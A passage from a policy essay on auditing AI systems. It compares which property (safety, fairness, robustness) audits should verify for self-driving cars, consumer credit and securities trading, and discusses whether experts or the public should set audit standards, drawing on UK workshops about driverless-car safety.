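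*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, goes further towards a working method. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability (which includes robustness), safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first rates the damage that a failure in each dimension could do as low, medium or high, and can skip any dimension rated low. For a program that inspects car bodies in a factory, the assessor could probably skip fairness. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, because if errors didn't matter, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well.

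For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, and picks criteria that would show whether the system stays within that limit. The assessor then looks for evidence in the data, the model, the surrounding software and the way the system operates. Finally, the assessor weighs conflicts between dimensions. For example, publishing more about a model can make it easier to attack.

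The catalogue contains no thresholds, because a figure that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which engineers often measure with the BLEU score. The score rates a program's output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. A German standards roadmap discussed a minimum of 35 for translating social media posts and 45 for medical letters, where a mistake can do more damage.

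This is a sensible design, but it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the first rating. A developer that rates fairness low can produce an assessment that looks complete without any fairness tests, so an auditor should publish the reason for every low rating. The catalogue also covers one AI component at a time and does not address how several interact. An assessor could apply all six dimensions to each of the 100 selling algorithms in the earlier example and still miss the fall in prices that they cause together.

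### The case for separate standards

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose only three common requirements in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* and want each industry to work out the details. A company would assess the risks before using a system, keep an audit trail so that investigators can analyse failures, and follow the rules of the place and industry where the system operates.

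Audit trails need to record different details in different applications. They are modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, but a medical device would need to record every keypress along with its sensor readings. Trading systems already record each trade, though Falco and colleagues think they may also need to record how the software helped make the decision. Knight Capital's case supports this. A list of its 4 million trades would have shown that something was wrong, but to find the cause quickly, staff needed to know which server had sent the orders and which function it was running.

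Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board for each industry, with local branches where necessary. This would mean more regulators to staff and fund, which they accept because they expect several small bodies to be more agile than one large one. They also want audit rules that a company either meets or doesn't. Such rules suit a limit on a trading account better than they suit careful driving, because whether a car was right to break a traffic rule to let an ambulance pass depends on the circumstances.

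Separate standards also reflect the initial priorities of the people who write them. The paper includes financial and emotional harm in its definition of safety, but it focuses on safety as perhaps the most immediate concern and sets aside effects on social justice. A lending oversight board with the same focus might check whether lenders were giving people loans they couldn't repay, but never compare how often lenders refused applicants from different groups.

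Any standard can go out of date, whether it covers one industry or all of them. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing more fixed standards does harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and nobody has the job of deciding which are obsolete. They propose a permanent board that would develop and update audit methods, with working groups for the risks of particular applications. One model for this board is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives American accountants guidance when new issues arise. The AI board would rely mainly on principles, supported by some minimum rules.

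They also give two reasons to distrust a fixed number. If a rule caps a measured bias and reducing bias costs money, developers will tend to stop just below the cap. If a test is public, its questions or similar ones can end up in the training data, so a model learns to pass without otherwise improving. A board could respond by changing the test.

These are good reasons to keep revising standards, but they don't show that every fixed standard is harmful. The EU's 2016 requirement that trading firms have a kill function is as useful now as it was then. A board would also need a way to decide which property each working group should examine first.

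### Five facts that decide what comes first

Driving, credit and trading have different priorities largely because of five facts about how each kind of system can fail.

Companies have the strongest reason to prevent failures that cost them money. After Knight's losses, trading firms need little persuasion from an auditor to prevent runaway orders. A lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan loses a little interest, but the applicant may be unable to buy the car they need for work. Outside auditors are most useful where the harm falls on people who have no say in how the company tests its system.

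Applications differ in whether a single event can reveal the harm. One video can show that a car drove into a closed lane, but a credit refusal letter looks the same whether or not the model is fair. To find unequal error rates like those in the two-group example, an auditor needs data on many applicants. This kind of harm can continue for years without any complaint that proves it.

Applications differ in whether anyone learns that a decision was wrong. A trading firm can check immediately whether an order broke a limit. A self-driving car's operator usually finds out within seconds whether the car hit something, although a near miss may go unnoticed. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Where ordinary records don't show the mistakes, an auditor has to obtain new evidence, such as the results of a few trial loans to refused applicants.

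The properties an audit should verify depend partly on whether anyone is trying to exploit the system. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 handles 99.99% of inputs correctly if they arrive by chance, but an opponent who finds the bad input can send it repeatedly and make the system fail every time. Trading algorithms constantly face opponents who profit from their mistakes, so a good average score is much less reassuring for them than for a system that faces only accidents.

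**What the law already requires.** An auditor can't approve a credit model that treats applicants differently by race, however well it predicts. The law may also supply a benchmark, such as Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. But the law is only a starting point, because it varies from place to place and can change faster than the harm does. For example, dropping the effects test for most American consumer credit did not make models any better at identifying good payers.

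| Fact | Self-driving cars | Consumer credit | Securities trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Passengers and other road users | Applicants; also the lender if its forecasts are wrong | The firm, then other investors |
| Does it show in one event? | A crash does; a higher crash rate shows only over many miles | Rarely; unfair gaps show only across many applicants | A runaway system does; collusion shows only over many trades |
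| Does anyone learn the right answer? | Usually, soon afterwards | Only for applicants who get a loan | Yes for limits, but often not for prices |
| Is anyone trying to exploit it? | Sometimes: hackers and people who obstruct cars | Sometimes: fraudsters | Constantly: rival traders and manipulators |
| What does the law require? | Britain: match a careful and competent driver; US: objective tests in preparation | US: no disparate treatment; also an effects test for home loans and in some states | US and EU: controls that block orders beyond set limits |
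| Property to verify first | Safety | Fairness | Robustness |

The last row requires judgement, because the facts can support different answers. A bank supervisor mainly worried about the bank's solvency would put accurate default forecasts ahead of fairness. Hacking could become the most urgent risk in driving if a single flaw let someone take control of a whole fleet, even one with a good crash record.

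The same facts suggest that one standard per industry would be too coarse. A bank's fraud detection model serves many of the same customers as its credit model, but criminals keep changing their methods to get past it. Customers also tend to tell the bank quickly when it blocks a genuine payment. Robustness to manipulation would probably be the most important property for that model, followed closely by fairness. The oversight board for finance that Falco and colleagues envision would therefore need different standards for two systems in the same bank.

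### Does robustness mean the same thing everywhere?

Auditors might still be able to share a standard for one property, robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, looked for what every robustness audit should have in common. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 people with relevant experience to rate them. At least 72% of respondents supported each requirement. Respondents' comments led the researchers to add a 44th, about models, data and software from outside suppliers.

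Many of the requirements concern how to run an audit, and these would work for all three applications. They include defining the terms, stating what the auditor could inspect, keeping logs, and reassessing the system after important changes. Measurement is harder to standardise. In the survey, 83% agreed that audits should use standardised robustness metrics, but 86% agreed that an audit should adapt its assessment to the domain. The final text of the adaptation requirement covers definitions, tests and thresholds.

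Those two views are compatible if metrics are shared only among similar systems. Still, 11% disagreed with standardised metrics, more than disagreed with any other requirement. Several respondents wanted common terms and reporting, but not identical tools or methods.

The survey is weak evidence that the requirements would improve an audit. About four-fifths of the respondents had three years or less of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. Only 8% of the people invited replied. The researchers have also not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

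The form of a robustness claim is the most useful thing that carries over between domains. Owotogbe and colleagues want each claim to identify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and what result is acceptable. Here are three invented claims in that form.

| System | Condition | Required behaviour | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Half the cones are missing from a closed lane at night | Stay out of the lane | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs |
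| Credit model | Unemployment doubles | Forecast the default rate accurately | Within 2 percentage points for each group |
| Trading system | The price feed fails | Block any order it can't value | Every order |

In the last three columns, the applications share only the headings, and a shared threshold would give absurd results. Suppose a regulator required every AI system to keep 95% of its normal performance under stress. A credit model whose AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 would pass, and a lender might reasonably tolerate that drop during a recession. But a car that normally detects every pedestrian would also pass if it missed one in 20 in heavy rain, and a trading control would pass if it let through one excess order in 20. At that rate, about 200,000 of Knight's 4 million trades would have gone ahead.

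Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards bodies should define what it takes to support a robustness claim, without imposing a single test, metric or threshold. Auditors would have to justify their choices and limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested. This rules out simple comparisons based on a single score, but the example above suggests that such comparisons would be worth little.

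### When no application is fixed

A general-purpose language model might help with a school essay, assess a loan application and write trading software on the same day. Its developer can't answer the five questions for every use, and may not even know about many of them.

Manheim and colleagues suggest that such models may have to pass "any and all" of the requirements for specific domains, because people will rely on a capable model for medical or legal advice even if the user agreement tells them not to. A developer that makes a service available therefore has some responsibility for how well the model performs it.

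That is fair for uses that a developer advertises or knows to be common. But as a general rule, it would be extremely demanding and prove less than it seems to. Suppose a model passes a fairness test in which it ranks loan applicants by income and repayment history. A lender then adds postcodes to the data and instructs the model to favour "stable neighbourhoods". The rankings could become unfair even though the model has not changed.

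Someone therefore has to audit the application as well as the model. Manheim and colleagues accept this, and expect such audits to require work from both the model's developer and the company that builds the application. Their example is a model that generates designs for physical objects, which should meet a higher standard if it will be used for car parts or dental implants than for online games.

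The lender's auditor may have very little access to a model that another company runs. Under the 44th requirement from Owotogbe and colleagues, the auditor should then identify the outside components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and say how limited access restricts the conclusion. In practice, the auditor could record which version of the model the lender used, repeat the fairness tests on every new version, and withdraw the finding if the supplier changes the model without notice.

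For an audit of the general-purpose model itself, two of the five facts are fairly clear even without a fixed application. The model could harm almost anyone, and some users will try to misuse it. This is a reason to start with resistance to misuse and with abilities that could cause great harm if misused. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework took roughly this approach, tracking cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

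Other people might draw up a different list. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveys plans for outside assessment in state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. It notes that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Without agreement on the risks, it is hard to agree on which property to verify, and even an agreed property is hard to measure.

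### Auditing developers against their own frameworks

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). But if an audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, the developer has chosen the target property, the measure and the threshold, even though the auditor is independent.

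Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of simulated cyberattacks. Developer A has promised not to release any model that succeeds in more than 20% of them, and developer B has set its limit at 60%. Both release models that succeed in 40%. An auditor who checks each developer against its own limit would report that only A broke its promise. The two models are equally dangerous by this measure, but the developer with the stricter policy looks worse. The easiest way for A to pass next year would be to raise its limit.

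Manheim and colleagues make a similar objection by analogy with accounting, where it would be unacceptable for a business to set the standards for its own accounts. They also criticise how OpenAI's 2023 framework handled models that exceeded a risk threshold. OpenAI could add safeguards until it was able to argue that the model was back below the threshold, which the company had set itself.

Defenders of this kind of audit can reply that an auditor's job is to establish facts, and that legislators and regulators should decide what to require. Manheim and colleagues offer some support for this too. A financial audit may show that a firm owes more than it owns, but the firm has not failed the audit, and creditors and regulators now have the information they need. Similarly, an audit of a developer's promises can expose false ones, and outsiders can criticise a published framework that promises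 too little. Developers can also revise their frameworks faster than a legislature can revise a statute, which matters when models change every few months.

This is a good reason to start with developers' frameworks, but not to stop there. Outsiders can compare developers only if auditors report the same facts about each one. In the example, a report that gives only "complied" or "did not comply" leaves out that both models succeeded in 40% of the attacks. The auditor should publish that figure beside each company's limit, and say whether the company has loosened the limit since the previous audit.

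The auditor should also list important harms that the framework leaves out. Discrimination was not among the risk categories that OpenAI tracked in 2023, so an auditor could have confirmed full compliance without learning anything about how the model treated loan applicants. A standards board could set a minimum list of harms and require developers to justify leaving out any they considered irrelevant. Where no good measure exists yet, the board could let developers propose their own, as long as the auditor could reject any that didn't fit the harm.

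## Is choosing the property a technical task?

Choosing the property is only partly a technical task. Engineers and statisticians can find out what a system does and what a test can measure. But they can't determine from data alone how much risk pedestrians should accept, or whether refusing a good payer is worse than lending to a defaulter. Some writers would still leave the choice to experts, while others regard it as political. A third group would let the public or its representatives set the aim and have experts turn it into tests.

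### The case for experts

An audit needs a property that someone can measure and a system can achieve. A city council could vote that driverless cars must never hit anyone, but a car could guarantee that only by staying parked. Voters could demand that a lender's model have equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable refusals across groups, without knowing that a model normally can't provide all three.

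Experts may also judge risks more accurately than the public. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. The public's top five concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts did not rank at all. The public put indoor radon and indoor air pollution at the bottom, while the experts rated both as high risks. The agency noticed that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities.

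Sunstein attributes many such mistakes to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, participants learned that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as asthma and diabetes. Self-driving cars could easily cause the same error, because a video of one hitting a cyclist may reach millions of people, but nobody can film the crashes they prevent.

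These are good reasons to let experts estimate risks, but weaker ones for letting them decide which risks are acceptable. Slovic found that people object more to a risk if it is involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed or potentially catastrophic. Suppose two fleets each kill ten people a year. One kills ten passengers in separate crashes, and the other kills ten pedestrians in one afternoon after a faulty update. Someone may object more strongly to the second fleet even though they know that both kill the same number of people.

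Sunstein replies that Slovic's evidence proves less than Slovic thinks, and that ideas such as dread and control need more analysis. This criticism is fair for dread, which may itself come from vivid examples, but less convincing for consent, since passengers chose to get into the car and pedestrians did not. Sunstein accepts that regulators should take such factors into account, and notes that an official analysis of arsenic limits included a 7% increase in the monetary value of the risk because exposure was involuntary and hard to control. Toxicologists could not derive that increase from arsenic's effects on the body.

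Experts also have biases. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Sunstein considers this difference small compared with the gap between toxicologists and everyone else. This difference could still matter a lot in an AI audit, because the engineers who know a system best usually work for its developer.

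### The case for politics

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements even when they test a factual claim. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

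Suppose a regulator thinks authorising a dangerous car would be k times as bad as holding back a safe one. If p is the probability that the car is dangerous, the regulator should authorise it only if kp is less than 1 − p, which means p must be below 1 / (k + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 5% if authorising a dangerous car is 19 times as bad. Tests can help estimate p and how many people each mistake would hurt, but the regulator still has to decide how to weigh one group's injuries against another's.

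An auditor makes a similar judgement when choosing a confidence level. A fleet would have to drive about 365 million miles without a death to meet a 99% level, compared with about 240 million for 95%. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

One objection is that scientists could report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%, and so has already made a value judgement. This goes too far, because if the regulator's limit is 5%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 2% or 4%, and an auditor who is unsure can publish a range.

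Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele thinks they have to make value judgements for practical reasons. An auditor is in much the same position, because a minister can't read the results of a million simulated drives. The auditor has to decide which failures to put in the summary and which to call serious.

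Rudner's argument shows that someone has to make a value judgement, but not that the public should make it. He wanted scientists to be open about their value judgements, and hoped that a "science of ethics" would eventually guide them.

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that engineers can build a fair algorithm only after somebody has settled what fairness means, and people disagree about that. Since no model can satisfy every definition, any choice favours some people's interests over others'. Wong concludes that, in a democracy, people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.

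Wong adapts four conditions that Daniels and Sabin developed for health services, which also have to turn down some reasonable claims. A lender like the one in the two-group example would have to meet them as follows:

- **Publicity.** The lender publishes its measure of fairness and its reasons, and explains in plain language who gains and who loses. It would have to disclose that it refuses good payers far more often in group B than in group A.
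- **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people could accept. Wong favours a stricter version, under which the lender looks for the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the choice, and the lender reconsiders it when new evidence appears.
- **Regulation.** A public body makes sure that the lender meets the other three conditions.

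Wong would not accept a vote alone. One group of researchers asked people online which inputs an algorithm could fairly use, and designed the algorithm around their votes. Wong objects that counting preferences involves no exchange of reasons. If group A had more voters than group B, it could choose a measure that suited its own members without hearing group B's objections.

The relevance condition resembles public reason, an idea developed by political philosophers such as John Rawls. Public reason requires people who make binding rules to justify them with reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. This would stop a lender from defending its model on religious grounds. It would also stop an applicant from complaining about losing an unfair advantage that earlier lenders had given to people of the applicant's religion.

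Public reason narrows the choice but often doesn't settle it, because a reasonable person could defend either equal error rates or equally reliable refusals. The stricter test has a similar problem, because people refused loans they would have repaid have a strong complaint, but so do people whom a more lenient lender would leave with debts they can't repay. Wong admits that the test alone can't settle competing claims.

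Wong calls fairness in algorithms "first and foremost" a political issue, but concedes that a technical approach is enough when people already agree on what fairness means and how much it matters compared with other goals. The same reasoning applies to other properties. For example, people did not need a public debate to agree that Knight Capital's router should not buy more shares than its customers ordered.

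### Dividing the work

Britain's approach to self-driving cars combines the two positions. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission wrote that how safe the cars should be is "a political question, best taken by ministers". Parliament then set the aim, the minister is turning it into principles, and specialists will have to turn the principles into tests. The Department for Transport invited anyone to comment on the draft and said they did "not need technical expertise" to do so.

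This arrangement gives each group the work it can do best, and voters can remove a government that sets the wrong aim. It also fits the distinction in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) between disagreements over what fairness means, which are about values, and disagreements over how to measure an agreed meaning, which are about the assumptions behind a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, because mathematical language makes the argument harder to follow for the people a system affects most.

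But they also show that the experts' measurements involve value judgements too. Even the right way to measure a person's height depends on what the measurement is for. A kitchen designer who relies on standing height may install a worktop that a wheelchair user can't reach.

Universal Credit, a British benefits system, is a more serious example. It measured income by adding up the wages a person received in a one-month period. Someone whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. The measure could have this effect without anyone deciding that people with irregular paydays deserved less money.

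Jacobs and Wallach also discuss a model that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It measured a patient's need by the expected cost of their care. But past spending on Black patients had been lower than on white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. A legislature could have set a good aim, such as helping the sickest people first, and still got this result.

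A lender could make the same kind of mistake when it defines default. Suppose its engineers count anyone more than 30 days late with a payment as a defaulter, and 60 of 100 such borrowers are seasonal workers who later repay in full. The model may learn to refuse seasonal workers, although the lender lost almost nothing on them.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking what happens to people when an organisation uses a measure, and whether those consequences are acceptable. Adding this check could improve the division of work. Before adopting a measure, the experts would show the legislature or regulator that set the aim how the measure would affect some typical cases, such as a seasonal worker who always repays late. The legislature or regulator could then see that something was wrong without understanding the model.

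But they go too far in writing that measurement involves assumptions and is "thus never objective", because an auditor can test many assumptions. Whether spending reflects illness is a factual question, and researchers answered it by comparing the model's predicted costs with patients' health. The researchers also relied on the value judgement that equally sick people should have an equal chance of help, but few people would dispute it.

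### Which decisions depend on values?

An audit involves four decisions that someone could treat as technical: which property to verify, how to measure it, where to set the threshold, and how much to give up to meet it.

| Decision | Self-driving cars | Consumer credit | Securities trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Value, but most people agree on safety | Value, and people disagree about fairness | Value, but most people agree that systems should stay within limits |
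| Measure | Mostly fact: which tests predict injuries? | Both: which errors matter, and can anyone observe them? | Mostly fact: does a simulated crisis resemble a real one? |
| Threshold | Value, within what cars can achieve | Value, within what the data allow | Mostly fact for the firm's own losses; value for other people's |
| Acceptable cost | Value: later benefits or more injuries | Value: lower profits or more wrongly refused applicants | Value: costlier trading or more frequent disruption |

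**Driving.** Engineers can find out whether hard braking in a simulator predicts injuries on the road. But a measure that combines different kinds of injury needs a weight for each kind. Suppose that over the same distance, car A causes 10 serious injuries and 100 minor ones, while car B causes 5 serious injuries and 300 minor ones. Car A is safer if a serious injury is 20 times as bad as a minor one, and car B is safer if it is 50 times as bad. They are equally safe at 40 times. Doctors can describe how each kind of injury affects people's lives, which should inform the weight, but medical evidence alone can't determine it.

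Choosing the benchmark driver is also a value judgement, though facts limit the choice, since a standard that no car can meet would not prevent any injuries. Engineers can estimate how long a stricter standard would delay the cars, but whether the people who would benefit from earlier deployment should have to wait is a value judgement.

**Credit.** Suppose a lender gains $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults. It makes the most money by refusing everyone whose risk of default is above 20%, because 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000) = 0.2. If a successful loan is also worth $1,000 to the borrower, and the lender counts that, the cut-off rises to 33%. If the lender also counts $2,000 of harm to the borrower from a default, the cut-off falls to 25%. A statistician can estimate these amounts, but deciding whose gains and losses to include is a value judgement. Upstart and its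 monitor disagreed about a related question, which was how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

Measuring fairness can also involve a value judgement about privacy and identity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that estimating people's race or gender from other data is likely to cause harm, even when the intentions are good. The warning is strongest when an organisation labels individuals and acts on the labels, and weaker when an auditor uses the estimates only to compare groups, because the auditor might not be able to detect discrimination without them.

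A trading firm can decide how much of its own money to risk, and experts can advise it on how much it could lose. But it is no longer reasonable for the firm to decide alone when other investors share the losses. Suppose a looser risk limit would earn the firm an extra $3 million a year, but add $2 million to its own expected losses and $4 million to other people's. The firm would gain $1 million by loosening the limit, although total expected losses would rise by $6 million, twice the extra earnings. A regulator has good reason to forbid that. The choice would be harder if the looser limit also made trading cheaper for millions of small investors.

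Almost every decision in the table contains some value judgement, so that alone is a poor reason to involve the public. Experts can safely act on values that nearly everyone shares. The case for a political decision is strongest when reasonable people disagree and the choice makes some of them worse off, which happens more often in credit than in trading controls.

### Who writes the tests?

Governments often leave technical details to standards bodies, whose committees may include companies, laboratories and academics. These committees know what laboratories can do, and may be able to revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. But their members are unelected, and some work for companies the standard will affect.

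Manheim and colleagues think that standards led by the AI industry lack credibility. They want audits to include ethical considerations and the people a system affects, but think this is not enough unless AI also adopts governance like that in aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The German Marshall Fund paper on audit-washing warns that audits will not make companies accountable until there are adequate standards that people understand.

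A committee can make a political choice without noticing. Suppose it writes a test of whether cars detect pedestrians, and specifies daylight trials with adult-sized dummies because most laboratories already own the dummies. A car could pass and still be bad at detecting children at night. The committee has decided whose safety to test, even if its members discussed only the cost of equipment.

Public authorities don't have to leave such details to private bodies. The European Commission itself set the rule that trading firms must receive alerts within five seconds. Where a government does rely on a private committee, Wong's four conditions are a reasonable test of its legitimacy. They require the committee to publish its reasons, involve the people its standard affects, allow challenges, and answer to a public authority that can reject its work. Giving a cycling charity a seat would achieve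 little if it couldn't afford to send anyone to meetings, or if companies could always outvote it.

### Who is "the public"?

People who want the public to decide may have different institutions in mind. Legislatures have the clearest authority because voters elect them. They are well suited to setting broad aims, but their laws often leave important choices unclear. More than fifty years after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lawyers still disagree about whether it covers unintentional discrimination. Wong adds that laws change slowly, and that algorithms can disadvantage groups that no law protects. Some people affected by these decisions also can't vote, such as a child crossing the road or a foreign investor who loses money in an American market crash.

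Regulators have more expertise and can act faster, but their authority comes from the legislature. The dispute over the effects test, for example, is largely about whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed the law that Congress wrote. Regulators also consult the public, but people decide for themselves whether to respond, so a thousand replies may represent only a few well-organised groups.

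Courts are better placed to reject an unjustified test than to design a good one. They can protect someone whom the majority ignores, because an applicant refused credit who has a good legal argument doesn't need to persuade millions of voters. Judges also have to give reasons. But they hear only the disputes that people bring to them, often after the harm has happened, and they apply aims that others have written into law.

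In a deliberative body, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and discusses it. The British Department for Transport used this method in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. In principle, such bodies could correct the factual mistakes that worry Sunstein and provide the exchange of reasons that Wong wants. But nobody elects the members, and the organisers choose the questions and the witnesses. Sunstein also notes that like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking together, so the organisers need to recruit people who disagree.

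*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes broad public participation in decisions about AI, partly because it would use a lot of resources and duplicate existing institutions. The objection about duplication is persuasive for British self-driving cars, since Parliament has set the aim and must approve the principles. It is weaker where existing institutions leave a disputed choice to a company, as many American states now do with the balance between accuracy and fairness in car loans. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but argues that eight common objections to it are misconceptions.

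There is also an argument for keeping such decisions out of public view. *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), argues that rules about risk endorse some people's cultural outlook over others'. It suggests that the best defence of expert cost-benefit analysis might be that it obscures this, and so protects the law from cultural conflict. That could prevent conflict for a while, but people may trust the experts less if they later discover that a technical figure contained a political choice. Kahan and colleagues would prefer procedures that respond to public opinion while remaining rational and respecting different outlooks.

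Such procedures would be most useful for the few decisions that are both important and disputed. A public panel could sensibly discuss how many minor injuries are as bad as one serious injury, but it would have much less to contribute on how closely a simulator has to match a test track.

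## What happens when the public is asked to choose?

People can give thoughtful answers about what an AI system should do, but their answers depend a good deal on what they have just learned and which options they are offered. The authority that asks them is usually free to decide otherwise. Britain's self-driving car policy is a useful test because the government discussed its safety standard with the public while drafting its principles.

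### Six workshops on careful driving

The research firms DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran six workshops with 84 people for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They held one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. Participants watched a video about self-driving cars, questioned an expert, and worked through road scenarios and types of safety evidence. Before and after the workshops, they answered surveys on whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the cars' safety.

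| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

The organisers' explanation probably caused much of this change. Many participants first took "careful and competent" to mean ordinary driving. The organisers then showed them a graph ranking careful and competent drivers above the average driver, and the researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark may have received more support with the graph than it would have with the phrase alone.

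The explanation may also have led some of the 73% to endorse a stricter benchmark than the one in the draft. The researchers equate the draft's benchmark with "the very best drivers", but British courts use it as the standard that every driver should meet. The organisers could have tested for this effect by showing the graph in half the workshops and only the legal definition in the others.

The crash statistics mainly reinforced what participants already believed, although supporters of deliberation hope that it will correct factual mistakes. Participants who thought most drivers were careful considered the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who disagreed thought it high. A few rural non-drivers did change their minds, and one recalled hearing about accidents on a local road almost daily. Several participants recognised that they remembered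 bad driving more vividly than good driving.

People's experience of the roads also affected their views. Most drivers thought most other drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-drivers' group agreed. Workshops that included only drivers would not have revealed this disagreement.

Participants agreed more about who should set and check the standard. They wanted the government to set it and distrusted safety evidence from manufacturers. When the final survey asked which type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits. Another 16 chose real-world results such as crash data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human. One Leicester driver worried that companies would start well and then let their standards slip.

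Participants found it easier to describe careful driving as behaviour than as a crash rate. They mentioned anticipating hazards, leaving space, staying calm and being considerate. Some suggested using an advanced driving test or an experienced instructor as the benchmark.

### What reached the draft principles

Some of these views match the draft that the Department for Transport published in June 2026, and others do not.

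| What participants suggested | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Describe good driving as behaviour | Bases its principles mainly on behaviour |
| Require consideration for others | Tells cars to be considerate around people most at risk |
| Make the standard concrete and measurable | Gives hardly any measures and no thresholds |
| Demand more than careful and competent driving (some participants) | Sets the minimum that the Act allows |
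| Set a numerical target (one participant) | Sets no target |
| Have independent bodies check the cars | Leaves this to other parts of the regulatory system |

Even where the draft matches the workshops, the workshops may not have been the reason. The department had already heard about similar behaviours in its call for evidence, and it cites both sources. Parliament had written "careful and competent" into the Act in 2024, so the participants couldn't replace the phrase, although some would have preferred "safe and competent". The main choice still open was whether to require more than the minimum.

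The Department for Transport had promised only that the findings would "inform" the principles (*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles*, 2026). It published the research and the draft principles on the same day, so outsiders could not use the findings to argue about the wording before the draft was out.

An earlier consultation, under the previous government, had proposed the same standard. Of the respondents, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that self-driving cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Raising the standard to satisfy the first group would have strengthened the second group's objection.

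The difference between 56% support in the consultation and 73% in the workshops does not show that support rose, because the consultation's respondents chose whether to take part and had not spent a session questioning an expert. The workshop participants were not a representative sample of the public either, as the researchers make clear.

### When is an explanation worth some accuracy?

People may also want different properties from AI in different uses. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They met for five days,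 heard expert witnesses and received £500 each.

The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert but could give no explanation.

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
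| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors thought mainly about the lives an accurate system could save. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Even so, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for kidney patients to get an explanation, though not important enough to accept a worse match.

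For job applications, jurors placed less weight on accuracy because there might not be one best candidate. An explanation could also help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, many jurors doubted that the data were objective and wanted people to be able to find and challenge bias. Others thought an AI system might correct the biases of individual police officers.

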